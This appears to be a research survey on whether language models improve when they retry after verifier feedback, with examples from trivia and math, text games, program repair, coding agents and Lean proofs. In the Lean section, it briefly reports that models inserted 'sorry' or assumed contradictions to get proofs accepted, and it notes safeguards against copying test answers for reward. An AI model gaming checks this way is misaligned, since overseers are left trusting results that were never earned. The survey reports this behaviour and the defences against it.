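Word counts are an unusually simple case, because the verifier's feedback states exactly what has to change. For a math problem, useful feedback has to explain a mistake in the reasoning. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of feedback with five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which reasoned at length before answering. The nine tests covered math, science, general knowledge and five-digit multiplication.

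After a wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds. Every prompt included its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The researchers compared three levels of feedback:

1. The message reported only that the answer was wrong.
2. The model being tested wrote the feedback itself, after seeing the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution.
3. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the feedback from the same information.

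At the second and third levels, the feedback was supposed to explain the error without revealing the answer, and software masked the answer if it appeared anyway. This external feedback was unusually well informed, since a real system rarely has the solution.

Better feedback helped considerably. Moving from the first level of feedback to the third raised Llama 4 Maverick's final score from about 47 to 73 percent on AIME, a competition for high-school students, and from about 86 to 96.5 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The AIME gain is smaller than it sounds, because the 2024 competition had only 30 problems and the difference is eight of them.

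Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which scores leveled off. The paper compares these scores with a target, the score a model would reach if it acted on all the valid feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 percent below their targets on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below on GPQA. The hardest test was multiplication in base 16, on which no model scored above 20 percent. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication.

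To find out why problems remained unsolved, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the failures. These are its results for the version of Claude that reasoned at length:

| Test | Valid feedback, not followed | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
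| AIME | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two people checked a sample and agreed with o4-mini 96 percent of the time. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the models' resistance to feedback, which they call feedback friction.

The table also shows how much this experiment differs from the word-count experiment. On two of the four tests, more than a quarter of the remaining failures came from wrong or unhelpful feedback, even though the feedback's author had seen the answer. The category of valid feedback that the model did not follow is also broad, and can include cases where the model ignores a hint, tries to use it but can't do the math, or has never learned the fact in question. A hint can't supply that fact if software masks it.

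One of the paper's examples of resistance is doubtful. A multiple-choice question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, and the answer key marks wheat as wrong. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. Most histories of the subject begin with those varieties. The feedback hinted at a different cereal without naming it, and the model kept its answer. If the key is wrong, the feedback was a false rejection and the model was right to resist it.

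In a more convincing example, Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. It answered 1/4 instead of 1/2 because it assumed that the points closest to the center form a smaller rectangle. It then received feedback that the boundaries are slanted lines. When the researchers asked whether it had changed its understanding of the problem, the model said yes and described the lines correctly. But in its next attempt, it described the region as a square with sides half as long as the rectangle's shorter side, and it answered 1/4 again. In more than 95 percent of cases across all the tests, models said they understood the feedback. A feedback loop should not treat such a confirmation as a sign that the next answer will be better.

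Models were also slower to change answers that they gave consistently. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and measured how much they varied. Feedback corrected 40 to 80 percent of the errors on questions where the answers varied widely, but almost none where nearly all the answers agreed. Flawed answer keys may contribute to this pattern, because a capable model will consistently give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong. A second measure of confidence, based on the answer's token probabilities, did not reliably predict improvement.

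As in the word-count experiment, many models returned to rejected answers. On multiple-choice questions, they often repeated the same one or two options instead of trying each in turn. Raising the randomness of sampling in each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Another version drew 25 answers per round and discarded any that the loop had already rejected. This raised the scores further, but they still fell short of the targets. Part of the gain may come from drawing far more answers than the ordinary loop did.

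## Text games and program repair: what the rejection message adds

In the puzzle experiments, detailed rejection messages helped with Blocksworld but not with graph coloring. The two tasks differ in too many ways for us to tell which part of a message mattered. Text games allow a cleaner test because software can add the parts of a message one at a time while the game stays the same.

### One rejected command, four messages

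For *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal generated 50 small adventure games with a program called TextWorld. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game ran it from the beginning. If a command was impossible at that point, the validator rejected the plan and returned a message. The model had four calls per game, and every retry prompt included the rejected plan.

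In one game, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The table shows the message for this failure in each version of the loop, with the share of all 50 games that each model won.

| Message | Content for this failure | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state | 28% | 16% |
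| Location and observed value | Invalid action; location: command 1; observed: "open chest" | 36% | 18% |
| Valid alternatives added, in prose | The location and observed value, plus 12 valid commands, including "take spork from type 4 chest" | 70% | 58% |
| Valid alternatives added, in a keyed record | The same information in named JSON fields, with a label for the type of failure | 72% | 58% |

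The software counts from zero, so "command 1" is the second command. Quoting the rejected command removes that ambiguity, but it hardly helped. Qwen scored 8 points higher with the location and observed value than with the raw error, but most of that difference came from games it won on the first call, before it had received any message (11 versus 8). After a rejection, it won another 7 games with the location and observed value, 6 with the raw error, and 26 with the alternatives in prose.

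Rejection messages written as keyed JSON records led to almost the same success as prose messages, although they needed somewhat fewer calls (130 versus 147 for Qwen). A developer can choose JSON because it is easier to log and process, but it is unlikely to improve the model's repairs much.

With the raw error, the model won no more games in a subset of 15 when the limit was raised from four calls to eight. The model always picked the most likely token in these runs, which makes it more likely to repeat a plan. However, the messages ranked the same when Ray and Goyal sampled Qwen's tokens at random. Over 60 runs, Qwen won 28 percent with the raw error, 68 percent with prose alternatives and 73 percent with the keyed record.

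### Feedback or new information about the task

The list of valid commands is feedback in that its content depends on where the model's plan failed. But it describes the game rather than the mistake, showing which objects are present and which names the game accepts, such as "type 4 chest" instead of "chest". In the example, it also contained the command that completed the winning plan.

A model that saw such lists before its first attempt might do just as well without any rejection. Ray and Goyal did not test this, or a misleading control such as a list from another point in the game. Their experiment shows that the alternatives helped, but not how much of the benefit came from receiving them as a correction.

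The remaining failures suggest that the list mainly showed the model which commands were valid and did less to show which would reach the goal. With the raw error, 35 of Qwen's 36 lost games ended on an invalid command. With alternatives in prose, only 2 of 15 did, and the other 13 ended on valid commands that did not reach the goal.

If software can list the valid options with little computation, it can use that list before the model makes a mistake. A game that accepted one command at a time could show the list at every step, or block every other command, as constrained decoding does with tokens. Program repair is different because no test suite can list the correct programs, and a failed test shows only how one program behaved on one input.

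### Running tests and revising the program

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its program keeps a running maximum that starts at 0. One test supplies the list −3, −1 and expects −1, but the program returns 0. The loop then works as follows:

1. The software runs the program on the tests.
2. If a test fails, the software records the input, the expected result and the actual result, or the error if the program crashed.
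3. The model, or another model, may write an explanation. Here, it would be that a maximum starting at 0 is wrong when every number is negative.
4. The model receives the task, the failed program and the message, and writes a new program.
5. The loop repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

In 2023, Olausson and colleagues studied this loop with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a set of programming problems, repair improved GPT-4's results over fresh attempts at an equal budget by at most 8 percent in relative terms, and in a case described in the first section it did slightly worse. Repair and fresh attempts tended to succeed on the same tasks, because programs that are easy to fix are usually also easy to write.

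The quality of the explanation in step 3 limited the gains. When a stronger model wrote the explanations for a weaker one, the loop beat both the weaker model's own repairs and fresh attempts at every budget. In a small study, replacing GPT-4's explanations with those of human programmers raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3 to 52.6 percent. An explanation from someone who understands the fault adds information that the test result lacks, so part of the gain comes from a second, better programmer.

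Simple feedback, which only tells the model that its program is wrong, can work nearly as well as test results. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison of message types, with one repair attempt per program. Test results led to the highest overall success rate, 66.6 percent, but simple feedback did slightly better on one of the two benchmarks.

### Placebos for a failed test

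An experiment can compare test feedback with a placebo, a retry prompt that looks similar but contains no information about the failure. This separates the effect of the information from the effect of retrying. Two researchers published such experiments in 2026, both with small models.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma compared four ways of retrying, with up to eight retries per task. The first section gave some results for two of them, fresh attempts and real feedback. The third was a placebo that showed the model its failed program with a notice that it was incorrect. The fourth asked the model to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

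| Retry prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test result | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test result and diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Including the test result raised success by 0 to 2.6 points over the placebo, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But showing the failed program lowered success by 6.1 points for the smallest model and 6.9 for the middle one, compared with repeating the task.

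Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which the model stays close to the program in its prompt. When the prompt included the failed program, 33 to 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14 percent for fresh attempts. Lengthening the prompt with solved examples from other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length was not the cause.

The penalty was larger for weaker models, with a correlation of 0.96 across six configurations. This is partly because stronger models fail fewer tasks at first, which leaves fewer cases where a bad retry method can do harm. But as a share of the tasks that failed at first, the penalty was still 14 to 18 percent for the four weakest configurations and only 11 and 7 percent for the two strongest, so stronger models do seem to lose less from seeing their own mistakes.

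*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used harder cases. It selected 290 model-task pairs, drawn from three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, for which eight earlier attempts had all failed the public tests. Each retry method then had four more attempts. A case counted as solved only if a program also passed a set of hidden tests.

| Retry prompt | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
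| Original task only | 26 |
| Failed program and instruction to correct it | 8 |
| Up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Failed program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |

The placebo had the same program, instruction and number of bullet points as the real feedback, but each bullet was a general requirement that would suit any task. The model solved 22 cases with real test results that it did not solve with the placebo, and 7 the other way round, a significant difference. In a separate sample of 60 cases, however, the model did better with the placebo.

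### Where the two studies disagree

İşcan found a measurable benefit from including the content of the test result, but Verma did not. Both found that showing the failed program alone was harmful. Neither found that the complete repair prompt beat a fresh attempt, so neither study gives a reason to prefer that prompt when retrying with a small model.

İşcan's and Verma's results are also closer than their conclusions. İşcan's 290 cases came from 512 failures among 1,587 combinations of model and task. Models solved 15 more cases with the test results than with the placebo, or about 5 percent of the sample. If that gain held for all 512 failures, it would add about 1.7 points to a score over all 1,587 combinations. Verma's differences of 0 to 2.6 points are compatible with an effect of that size, which an experiment with 378 tasks could easily miss. The feedback also differed, since İşcan's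 prompts listed up to six failed tests and always used the best program so far.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) draw on proofs, which the next section covers, to offer a way to reconcile the findings. A correct error message can undo some of the harm from showing the model a failed attempt, but still not make repair better than starting again. This fits İşcan's table, in which adding test results to the failed program raised the number solved from 8 to 26, the same number that fresh attempts solved.

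İşcan's follow-up experiments did not strengthen the case for content. They tested five more methods on programs that already passed some of the public tests. The two strongest sources of content were a method that described how the program had behaved on each test and one that showed the model its own nearly correct program, but each only tied with a placebo.

### Editing only the suspicious lines

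A test can also help without any message to the model, by showing software where to edit. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this with three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters, well above the sizes in the placebo studies. The software gives each line of a failed program a suspicion score,

f / √(F × (f + p)),

where F is the number of failing tests, and f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. If two tests fail and both run a certain line that no passing test runs, its score is 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1. If two passing tests run it too, the score falls to 0.71.

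The model then rewrote only the most suspicious lines and left the rest of the program unchanged. Jha compared this with writing a new program and, as a placebo, with rewriting an equally long stretch of code elsewhere. Each method had 16 attempts at each of 177 failed programs.

| Method | Successful attempts | Attempts that reproduced the failed program |
|---|---|---|
| New program | 10.1% | 10.2% |
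| Suspicious lines rewritten | 4.3% | 48.9% |
| Other lines rewritten | 1.1% | 41.4% |

Editing the suspicious lines seems to have worked better than editing other lines, though the difference was not significant for any single model. Starting over had a much larger advantage. Almost half of the targeted edits restored the deleted text exactly, probably because the surrounding code had led the model to write it originally. Discarding those attempts reduced but did not eliminate the gap between targeted edits and starting over (8.5 and 11.3 percent).

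A targeted edit takes about 22 generated tokens, compared with 371 for a new program. But 16 targeted edits together solved only 6.8 percent of the programs, fewer than a single fresh attempt did. The result held for two of the three models and for a fourth from another developer. The exception, Gemma 4, did slightly better with targeted edits, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Feedback that guides new proposals

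Information about past failures can be useful even if the model does not repair them. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) used language models to design mathematical operators, which are matrices that approximate derivatives when a computer solves equations about heat or fluid flow. A good operator is accurate and preserves properties of the original equations, such as conservation of energy.

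The model wrote a short program that specified the design, including the order of accuracy, the treatment of the boundaries and the quantity to optimize. Ordinary software then calculated the matrix's coefficients, and a separate verifier tested the result. An operator failed if it broke even one required identity, however well it did otherwise.

| Source of the proposals | Accepted by the verifier |
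|---|---|
| Language model, full measurements as feedback | 55.0% |
| Language model, archive of varied designs | 53.3% |
| Rules based on expert knowledge | 50.0% |
| Language model, structure only | 26.7% |
| Language model, no archive | 16.7% |
| Random search | 13.3% |

Full feedback achieved four times the acceptance rate of random search and performed about as well as expert rules. Structure alone did not differ significantly from random search. De Curtò and de Zarzà caution that the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the feedback, because the sequences of models and roles also varied between the versions.

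Revising a rejected design had no detectable advantage over proposing a new one. After a failure, the verifier accepted 20 of 42 revised designs (48 percent) and 25 of 55 new ones (45 percent). The type of failure may explain this. Of the 638 designs for which no valid coefficients existed and the software could identify the conflict, 637 violated the same group of equations, which link all parts of the operator. A local correction seldom resolves such a conflict. Measurements from many earlier designs can still show the model which kinds of design tend to work.

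The best operator came from the version with structure only, even though another version had a higher acceptance rate. An engineer who needs a steady supply of valid designs may therefore prefer different feedback than one who wants a single exceptional design.

### Agents that repair real software

Commercial coding agents work on whole projects rather than single functions. They search the files, edit them, run tests and decide when to stop. Researchers often evaluate them on SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source projects, with hidden tests that determine whether a fix is correct.

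Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured how much agents gain from running code. They gave Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Codex, with GPT-5.2, 200 bugs each. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In the other, the prompt forbade running the project's tests, and the researchers did not install the software the tests needed. These restrictions lowered the share of correct fixes by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not significant, and cut Claude Code's token use by more than half.

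The agents finished 54 to 66 percent of tasks with a single edit, so there was little to correct using test results. The models may also have seen some of these public bugs in training. Lin and colleagues addressed this with an older open model, which fixed 10 percent of the bugs with or without running code. That rate is too low to settle the question for stronger models.

Agents in these experiments mostly chose their own tests, and an agent that misunderstands a bug can write a wrong fix and a test that accepts it. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the two jobs to separate agents. The first writes a test from the bug report, without seeing any fix. The software checks that the test fails on the faulty project and then locks the test. The second agent repairs the project but cannot change the test. It sees the test's output after each attempt and can revise its fix up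 to five times.

In one case from the web framework Django, a function was supposed to reject any argument of the wrong type. The first fix checked the type only if the argument was not empty, so the function still accepted an empty list. The independent test used an empty list, and its failure led the agent to correct the condition.

The benefit depended on the quality of the tests. A useful test must fail on the faulty project and pass on the official fix. Of the tests written by Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, 22.2 percent met both conditions, compared with 87.8 percent for GPT-5.6. When Qwen3.5 did the repairs, it fixed 61.2 percent of the bugs without model-written tests, 57.3 percent with its own tests and 65.3 percent with GPT-5.6's. It probably did worse with its own tests because they rejected correct fixes.

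Stronger agents also improved. GPT-5.6 rose from 81.5 to 85.7 percent with tests it had written in the separate role, and to 89.7 percent with tests from the hidden set. Tao and colleagues did not compare these revisions with fresh attempts at equal cost.

### Training a model to use test results

The models in the placebo studies had learned to write programs but had not been trained specifically to revise them after a failed test. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 models to do this, using about 12,700 programming competition problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a reward.

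For each problem, the model had up to three attempts. After a failure on the public tests, it received the test output and tried again. Once a program passed those tests or the attempts ran out, the software ran private tests as well. The model could not see the private tests, so it could not earn a reward by copying expected answers from the feedback. The reward for a reply was

r − β × log(π / ρ).

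Here r is 1 if the final program passes every test and −1 if it fails any, and a reply without valid code gets −0.2. The second term, weighted by β, compares the reply's probability under the model being trained (π) with its probability under the original model (ρ). It discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the original.

Gehring and colleagues then compared revision with independent attempts on new problems, allowing three programs in both cases.

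| Model | Three independent programs | Up to three programs with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| 70 billion parameters, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

After training, the models did clearly better when they retried with feedback than when they made a fresh attempt. Before training, the two approaches had worked about equally well, much as in the later placebo studies. The smaller model got slightly worse at independent attempts, so its improvement came from what it did after a failure.

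A placebo test supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the real test output with output from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer errors, so they were using the content of the message. They had also learned to change their programs more between attempts. The original models often returned the same program, even when the message pointed out the error.

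Imitation was much less effective than reinforcement learning. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on examples of successful revisions left its score almost unchanged, at 27.2 percent. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, also found no benefit from training small models on error information, using a few hundred examples. On 40 hard tasks, the untrained model and a model trained on real errors each solved 8, while a model trained on errors assigned to the wrong tasks solved 10. With so few tasks, a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

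Tao and colleagues extended reinforcement learning to whole projects in September 2026, training Qwen3.5 separately for each role. The test writer received a reward only if its test failed on the faulty project and passed on the official fix, and a larger one if the test also distinguished other correct fixes from incorrect ones. The repair agent received 1.5 for a correct first fix and 1.0 for a correct revision, so careless first attempts risked a lower reward.

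| Source of the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen3.5 | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen3.5 | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Hidden tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Even after training, bad tests lowered the repair agent's score by 3.7 points. Most of its improvement from training was in the first fix. To measure how much better it had become at revision, Tao and colleagues trained another agent in the ordinary way, without feedback. The two agents were about equally good at first fixes (68.3 and 68.7 percent), but with the same tests, revision added 4.3 points for the agent trained with feedback and 1.6 for the other.

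Other recent systems use test results mainly to calculate rewards. In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to judge whole repairs and another to estimate which changed lines deserved the credit. Their repair model fixed 40.7 percent of the SWE-bench bugs, 22.9 points more than before training. This shows that test results can teach a model to write better fixes, but not that they can teach it to respond to a rejection.

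*Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) describes training a language model on compiler errors and failed tests from C++ programs. The best version solved 45.2 percent of the tasks in the first round and 61.5 percent within two. The evaluation had only 26 tasks, and the researchers had also used six of them in training. A second attempt without the feedback would also have raised the score.

### Faults that the tests do not cover

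Neither a better message nor a better-trained model can help if a faulty program passes the tests that the loop runs. Ray and Goyal saw this when they applied their loop to 15 programming tasks, each with one visible test. Qwen's first program passed the visible test every time, so the loop never sent a message. One of the 15 programs failed the hidden tests, but all four versions of the loop accepted it.

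Such cases were common in the larger studies. Of 488 incorrect programs in Jha's experiment, 212 passed every public test. With only the public tests, the software had enough information to choose suspicious lines in 44 of the 488 programs, or 9 percent. Adding up to 80 stricter tests per task raised that number to 177, but a deployed system would not have those tests. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, 81 to 100 percent of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the checks the agents chose to run.

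Generated tests are more likely to miss something when a fix has to meet broader requirements. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, tests that GPT-5.6 wrote raised its success rate by 0.7 points, while tests from the hidden set raised it by 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test, focused on one behavior, misses too much of what these fixes have to do. The typical bug in SWE-bench Pro has three hidden tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, compared with one in the easier set.

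## Machine-checked proofs: repair compared with a fresh attempt

Proof assistants are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. They very rarely accept a wrong proof, and a proof covers every case, whereas a faulty program can still pass a set of tests. This makes formal proofs a good setting for comparing repair with fresh attempts.

Most of the research below uses Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A Lean file contains a theorem and its proof. The proof consists largely of tactics, commands that carry out a step of reasoning or a whole routine. It can also use Mathlib, a large library of existing Lean definitions and theorems. When Lean compiles the file, it either accepts the proof or returns error messages.

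### A failed proof and its repair

Suppose a model has to prove that 2ab ≤ a² + b² for all real numbers a and b. It writes:

```
theorem two_ab (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  linarith
```

The first line states the theorem, and the second is the proof. The tactic `linarith` assumes the opposite of the theorem and looks for a contradiction by adding up multiples of known facts. It treats a², b² and ab as three unrelated quantities, so it finds none. Lean rejects the proof with this message (slightly simplified):

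```
line 2: linarith failed to find a contradiction
a b : ℝ
h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 < 2 * a * b
⊢ False
```

The message gives the location and type of the failure, followed by the proof state. The proof state lists what the proof can use at that point and, after the symbol ⊢, what it still has to prove. Here, `h` is the negation of the theorem, and "False" means that the tactic still has to derive a contradiction.

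The missing idea is that a square is never negative. Since (a − b)² ≥ 0, it follows that a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, which contradicts `h`. The repair replaces the second line:

```
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

`sq_nonneg` is Mathlib's theorem that squares are not negative, and `nlinarith` is a related tactic that also handles products. In Blocksworld, a message that the red block is not clear suggests the next action, whereas Lean's message identifies the faulty line but leaves the model to supply the idea about squares.

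Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, counted the messages that a small proof-writing model received on high-school competition problems. The failure in this example was the most common, at 22.6 percent of messages. Another 16.3 percent were for unknown names, and 13.6 percent were for goals that the proof left unproved.

### Why acceptance is strong evidence

Tactics are complicated programs that may contain bugs, but Lean does not rely on them to be correct. Each tactic produces a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. A bug in `linarith` can make a good proof fail, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. The kernel could have bugs too, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages,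 and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

The software around the kernel has to block shortcuts. Lean has a placeholder for gaps in unfinished proofs, `sorry`, which triggers only a warning. A file can also add axioms, assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. *AlgoVeri* found models using `sorry` or assuming a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Li and Li rejected any proof containing `sorry`. Their software also attached each proof to the original theorem, so a model could not substitute an easier one.

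False rejections are more likely than false acceptances. Lean rejects sound reasoning if the proof uses one outdated name. In Li and Li's experiment, 30 of the theorems used a notation for sums that the current Mathlib no longer accepts, so all 6,360 attempts to prove them failed. Their conclusions about single retries still hold when these theorems are excluded.

### One retry after a fixed failure

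Li and Li tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialist in Lean proofs. The problems came from MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems stated in Lean. For Qwen, they kept 167 problems that it had seldom or never solved in earlier attempts (its average success rate was 2.35 percent). They used 137 of these for DeepSeek-Prover.

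For each problem, the researchers took one of the model's failed proofs and the proof checker's message about it. They varied the retry prompt and sampled four answers to each version. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the four passed.

| Retry prompt | Qwen, out of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, out of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem and instruction only (fresh attempt) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
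| Notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and a similar message from another problem | 47 | 32 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and a similar message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Showing the models their own failed proofs more than halved the number of problems they solved, compared with a fresh attempt. This agrees with the placebo studies on ordinary code. A failed proof of a different theorem did no detectable harm, so the extra text alone cannot explain the loss. Qwen repeated its own failed proof exactly in 16.6 percent of answers when the prompt contained that proof, and in 0.6 percent when it contained the other theorem's proof. For DeepSeek-Prover, the figures were 60.8 and 1.6 percent. Copying probably explains part of the loss,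 but the experiment does not prove it.

Qwen solved 40 problems when given the failed proof and its error message, 27 with the failed proof and the wrong message, and 18 with the failed proof alone. The content of the message therefore helped, but even with the right message, Qwen did no better than with a fresh attempt.

Most of this recovery came from correcting outdated syntax. Qwen had written 50 of its failed proofs in the syntax of Lean 3, an older version, and many of the messages revealed this. On those 50 problems, the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, it raised the number only from 10 to 15, which could be due to chance.

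DeepSeek-Prover did not benefit from Lean's error messages, possibly because it lacked the information to act on them. Its developers had evaluated it with a version of Mathlib from August 2024. Of the names that Lean reported as unknown in its failed answers, 93 percent had been valid in that version, but Mathlib's maintainers had since renamed them. The error message identifies the old name but doesn't give the new one, so a model that has never seen the new name has to guess it.

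When the model wasn't given the failed proof, error messages from the same problem worked no better than error messages from other problems. An error message about a particular line may not help much if the model isn't given that line.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The notice of failure alone lowered Qwen's result from 45 to 33 but hardly changed DeepSeek-Prover's. The error message raised Qwen's result from 18 to 40 when the prompt included the instruction to produce a correct, complete proof, but only from 23 to 28 when Li and Li left that instruction out.

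### Up to 64 attempts

A single retry might be too short a test of repair, so Li and Li ran longer loops on 11 problems per model. They ran each problem ten times, with up to 64 attempts per run. The repair prompts included as many recent attempts as would fit, typically about seven for Qwen and 18 for DeepSeek-Prover.

| Earlier material in the prompt | Qwen: runs solved | DeepSeek-Prover: runs solved |
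|---|---|---|
| None (fresh attempts) | 62.8% | 75.3% |
| Error messages only | 63.6% | 67.3% |
| Failed proofs only | 22.7% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and their messages | 44.5% | 24.5% |
| Failed proofs and similar messages from other problems | 20.9% | 22.7% |

The pattern is the same as in the single retries. Correct messages roughly doubled Qwen's success when it could see its failed proofs but made no difference to DeepSeek-Prover. With only 11 problems, Qwen's 18-point deficit against fresh attempts could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's 51-point deficit is too large for that.

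Repair does even worse when the budget counts both prompt and output tokens. The average repair prompt had about 9,100 tokens for Qwen and 9,700 for DeepSeek-Prover, compared with 115 and 146 for a fresh attempt. With a limit of 200,000 tokens per run, repair was 26 points behind fresh attempts for Qwen and 74 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover. Under the method most favorable to repair, which counts only output tokens, repair was level with fresh attempts for Qwen but still 28 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover.

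Li and Li recommend leaving the failed proof out of the prompt. This is good advice for models like these two, but stronger models may make better use of their mistakes. Li and Li mention that refining proofs was cheaper than repeated fresh attempts for an agent built on frontier models with a library search tool.

### Programs that come with proofs

AlgoVeri, published in February 2026, tests models on 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting and finding the shortest path in a network. A model has to write the program and prove that it meets a formal specification. Each task exists in three languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to write more of it.

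Gemini 3 Flash kept improving over 15 rounds of repair in Dafny and Verus, and its success rate in Dafny nearly tripled. GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights, stopped improving after about three rounds. For GPT-OSS-120B, repair worked no better than fresh attempts in any of the three languages when both used the same total number of generations, and chains of 15 rounds often did worse.

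AlgoVeri does not compare repair with resampling for Gemini, so it cannot show that repair was better for that model. It does show that Gemini's later rounds were useful, unlike GPT-OSS's.

The language affected what Gemini had to repair. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax errors within a few rounds and then worked on the logic. In Verus, syntax errors persisted through all 15 rounds. In Lean, it often cited theorems that do not exist. After 15 rounds, it had solved 7.8 percent of the tasks in Lean, compared with 40.3 percent in Dafny.

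A search tool can help with missing theorems, since Lean reports that a name is unknown but not what to use instead. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, let the model search Mathlib after a failure and added the results to the repair prompt. This raised success rates by up to 40 percent over the same loop without search. In early tests, models kept submitting the same or similar failed proofs, so the researchers also added an optional record of past failures.

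### Training models to repair proofs

Llama models learned to use test results through reinforcement learning (see the previous section). In 2026, several groups tried to train models to use Lean's messages in the same way.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, created 260,000 training examples by damaging correct proofs, for example by replacing a theorem with a similar one or changing `nlinarith` to `linarith`. Each example pairs a damaged proof and Lean's message with the correct proof. Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters repaired 1.1 percent of 1,835 damaged proofs in one attempt. It repaired 27.4 percent after training to both repair proofs and explain the errors, and 31.2 percent after training only to repair them.

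These repairs are easier than most because a damaged proof still contains much of a correct one, while a model's own failed proof may rest on the wrong idea. The untrained model may also have known little Lean, so some of the gain could come from learning the language rather than learning to use the messages. The study did not compare repair with fresh attempts.

Li, Tian and Wang made that comparison and tested where to put the messages. One version of their training data listed all the messages after the proof, and the other inserted each message directly below the line that caused it. After training, the model had one attempt and one repair for each of 477 MiniF2F problems.

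| Method | Solved after one pass through the training data | Solved after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages after the proof | 272 | 246 |
| Messages below the faulty lines | 279 | 284 |

The original model solved 277 problems with two fresh attempts. The best repair version solved seven more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The placement of the error message mattered more, at least after two passes, when it changed the number solved by 38. Li, Tian and Wang suggest that a message next to the faulty line is easier for the model to connect with the error.

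Their main experiment had a much larger effect. They trained Goedel-Prover-V2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on a mixture of repairs and direct proofs. At each step, the software chose at random between starting again and repairing any earlier failed proof. The repair prompt contained only that proof and its messages. The table shows how many of 660 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, each version solved within 256 attempts.

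| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, fresh attempts | 41 |
| Trained on direct proofs only, fresh attempts | 44 |
| Trained on repairs and direct proofs, random choice | 104 |
| Trained on repairs and direct proofs, choice by a second model | 110 |

The version with random choice wrote about half as many tokens as the original model but read more than nine times as many. On the easier MiniF2F problems, random choice and the original model's fresh attempts both scored 84.4 percent.

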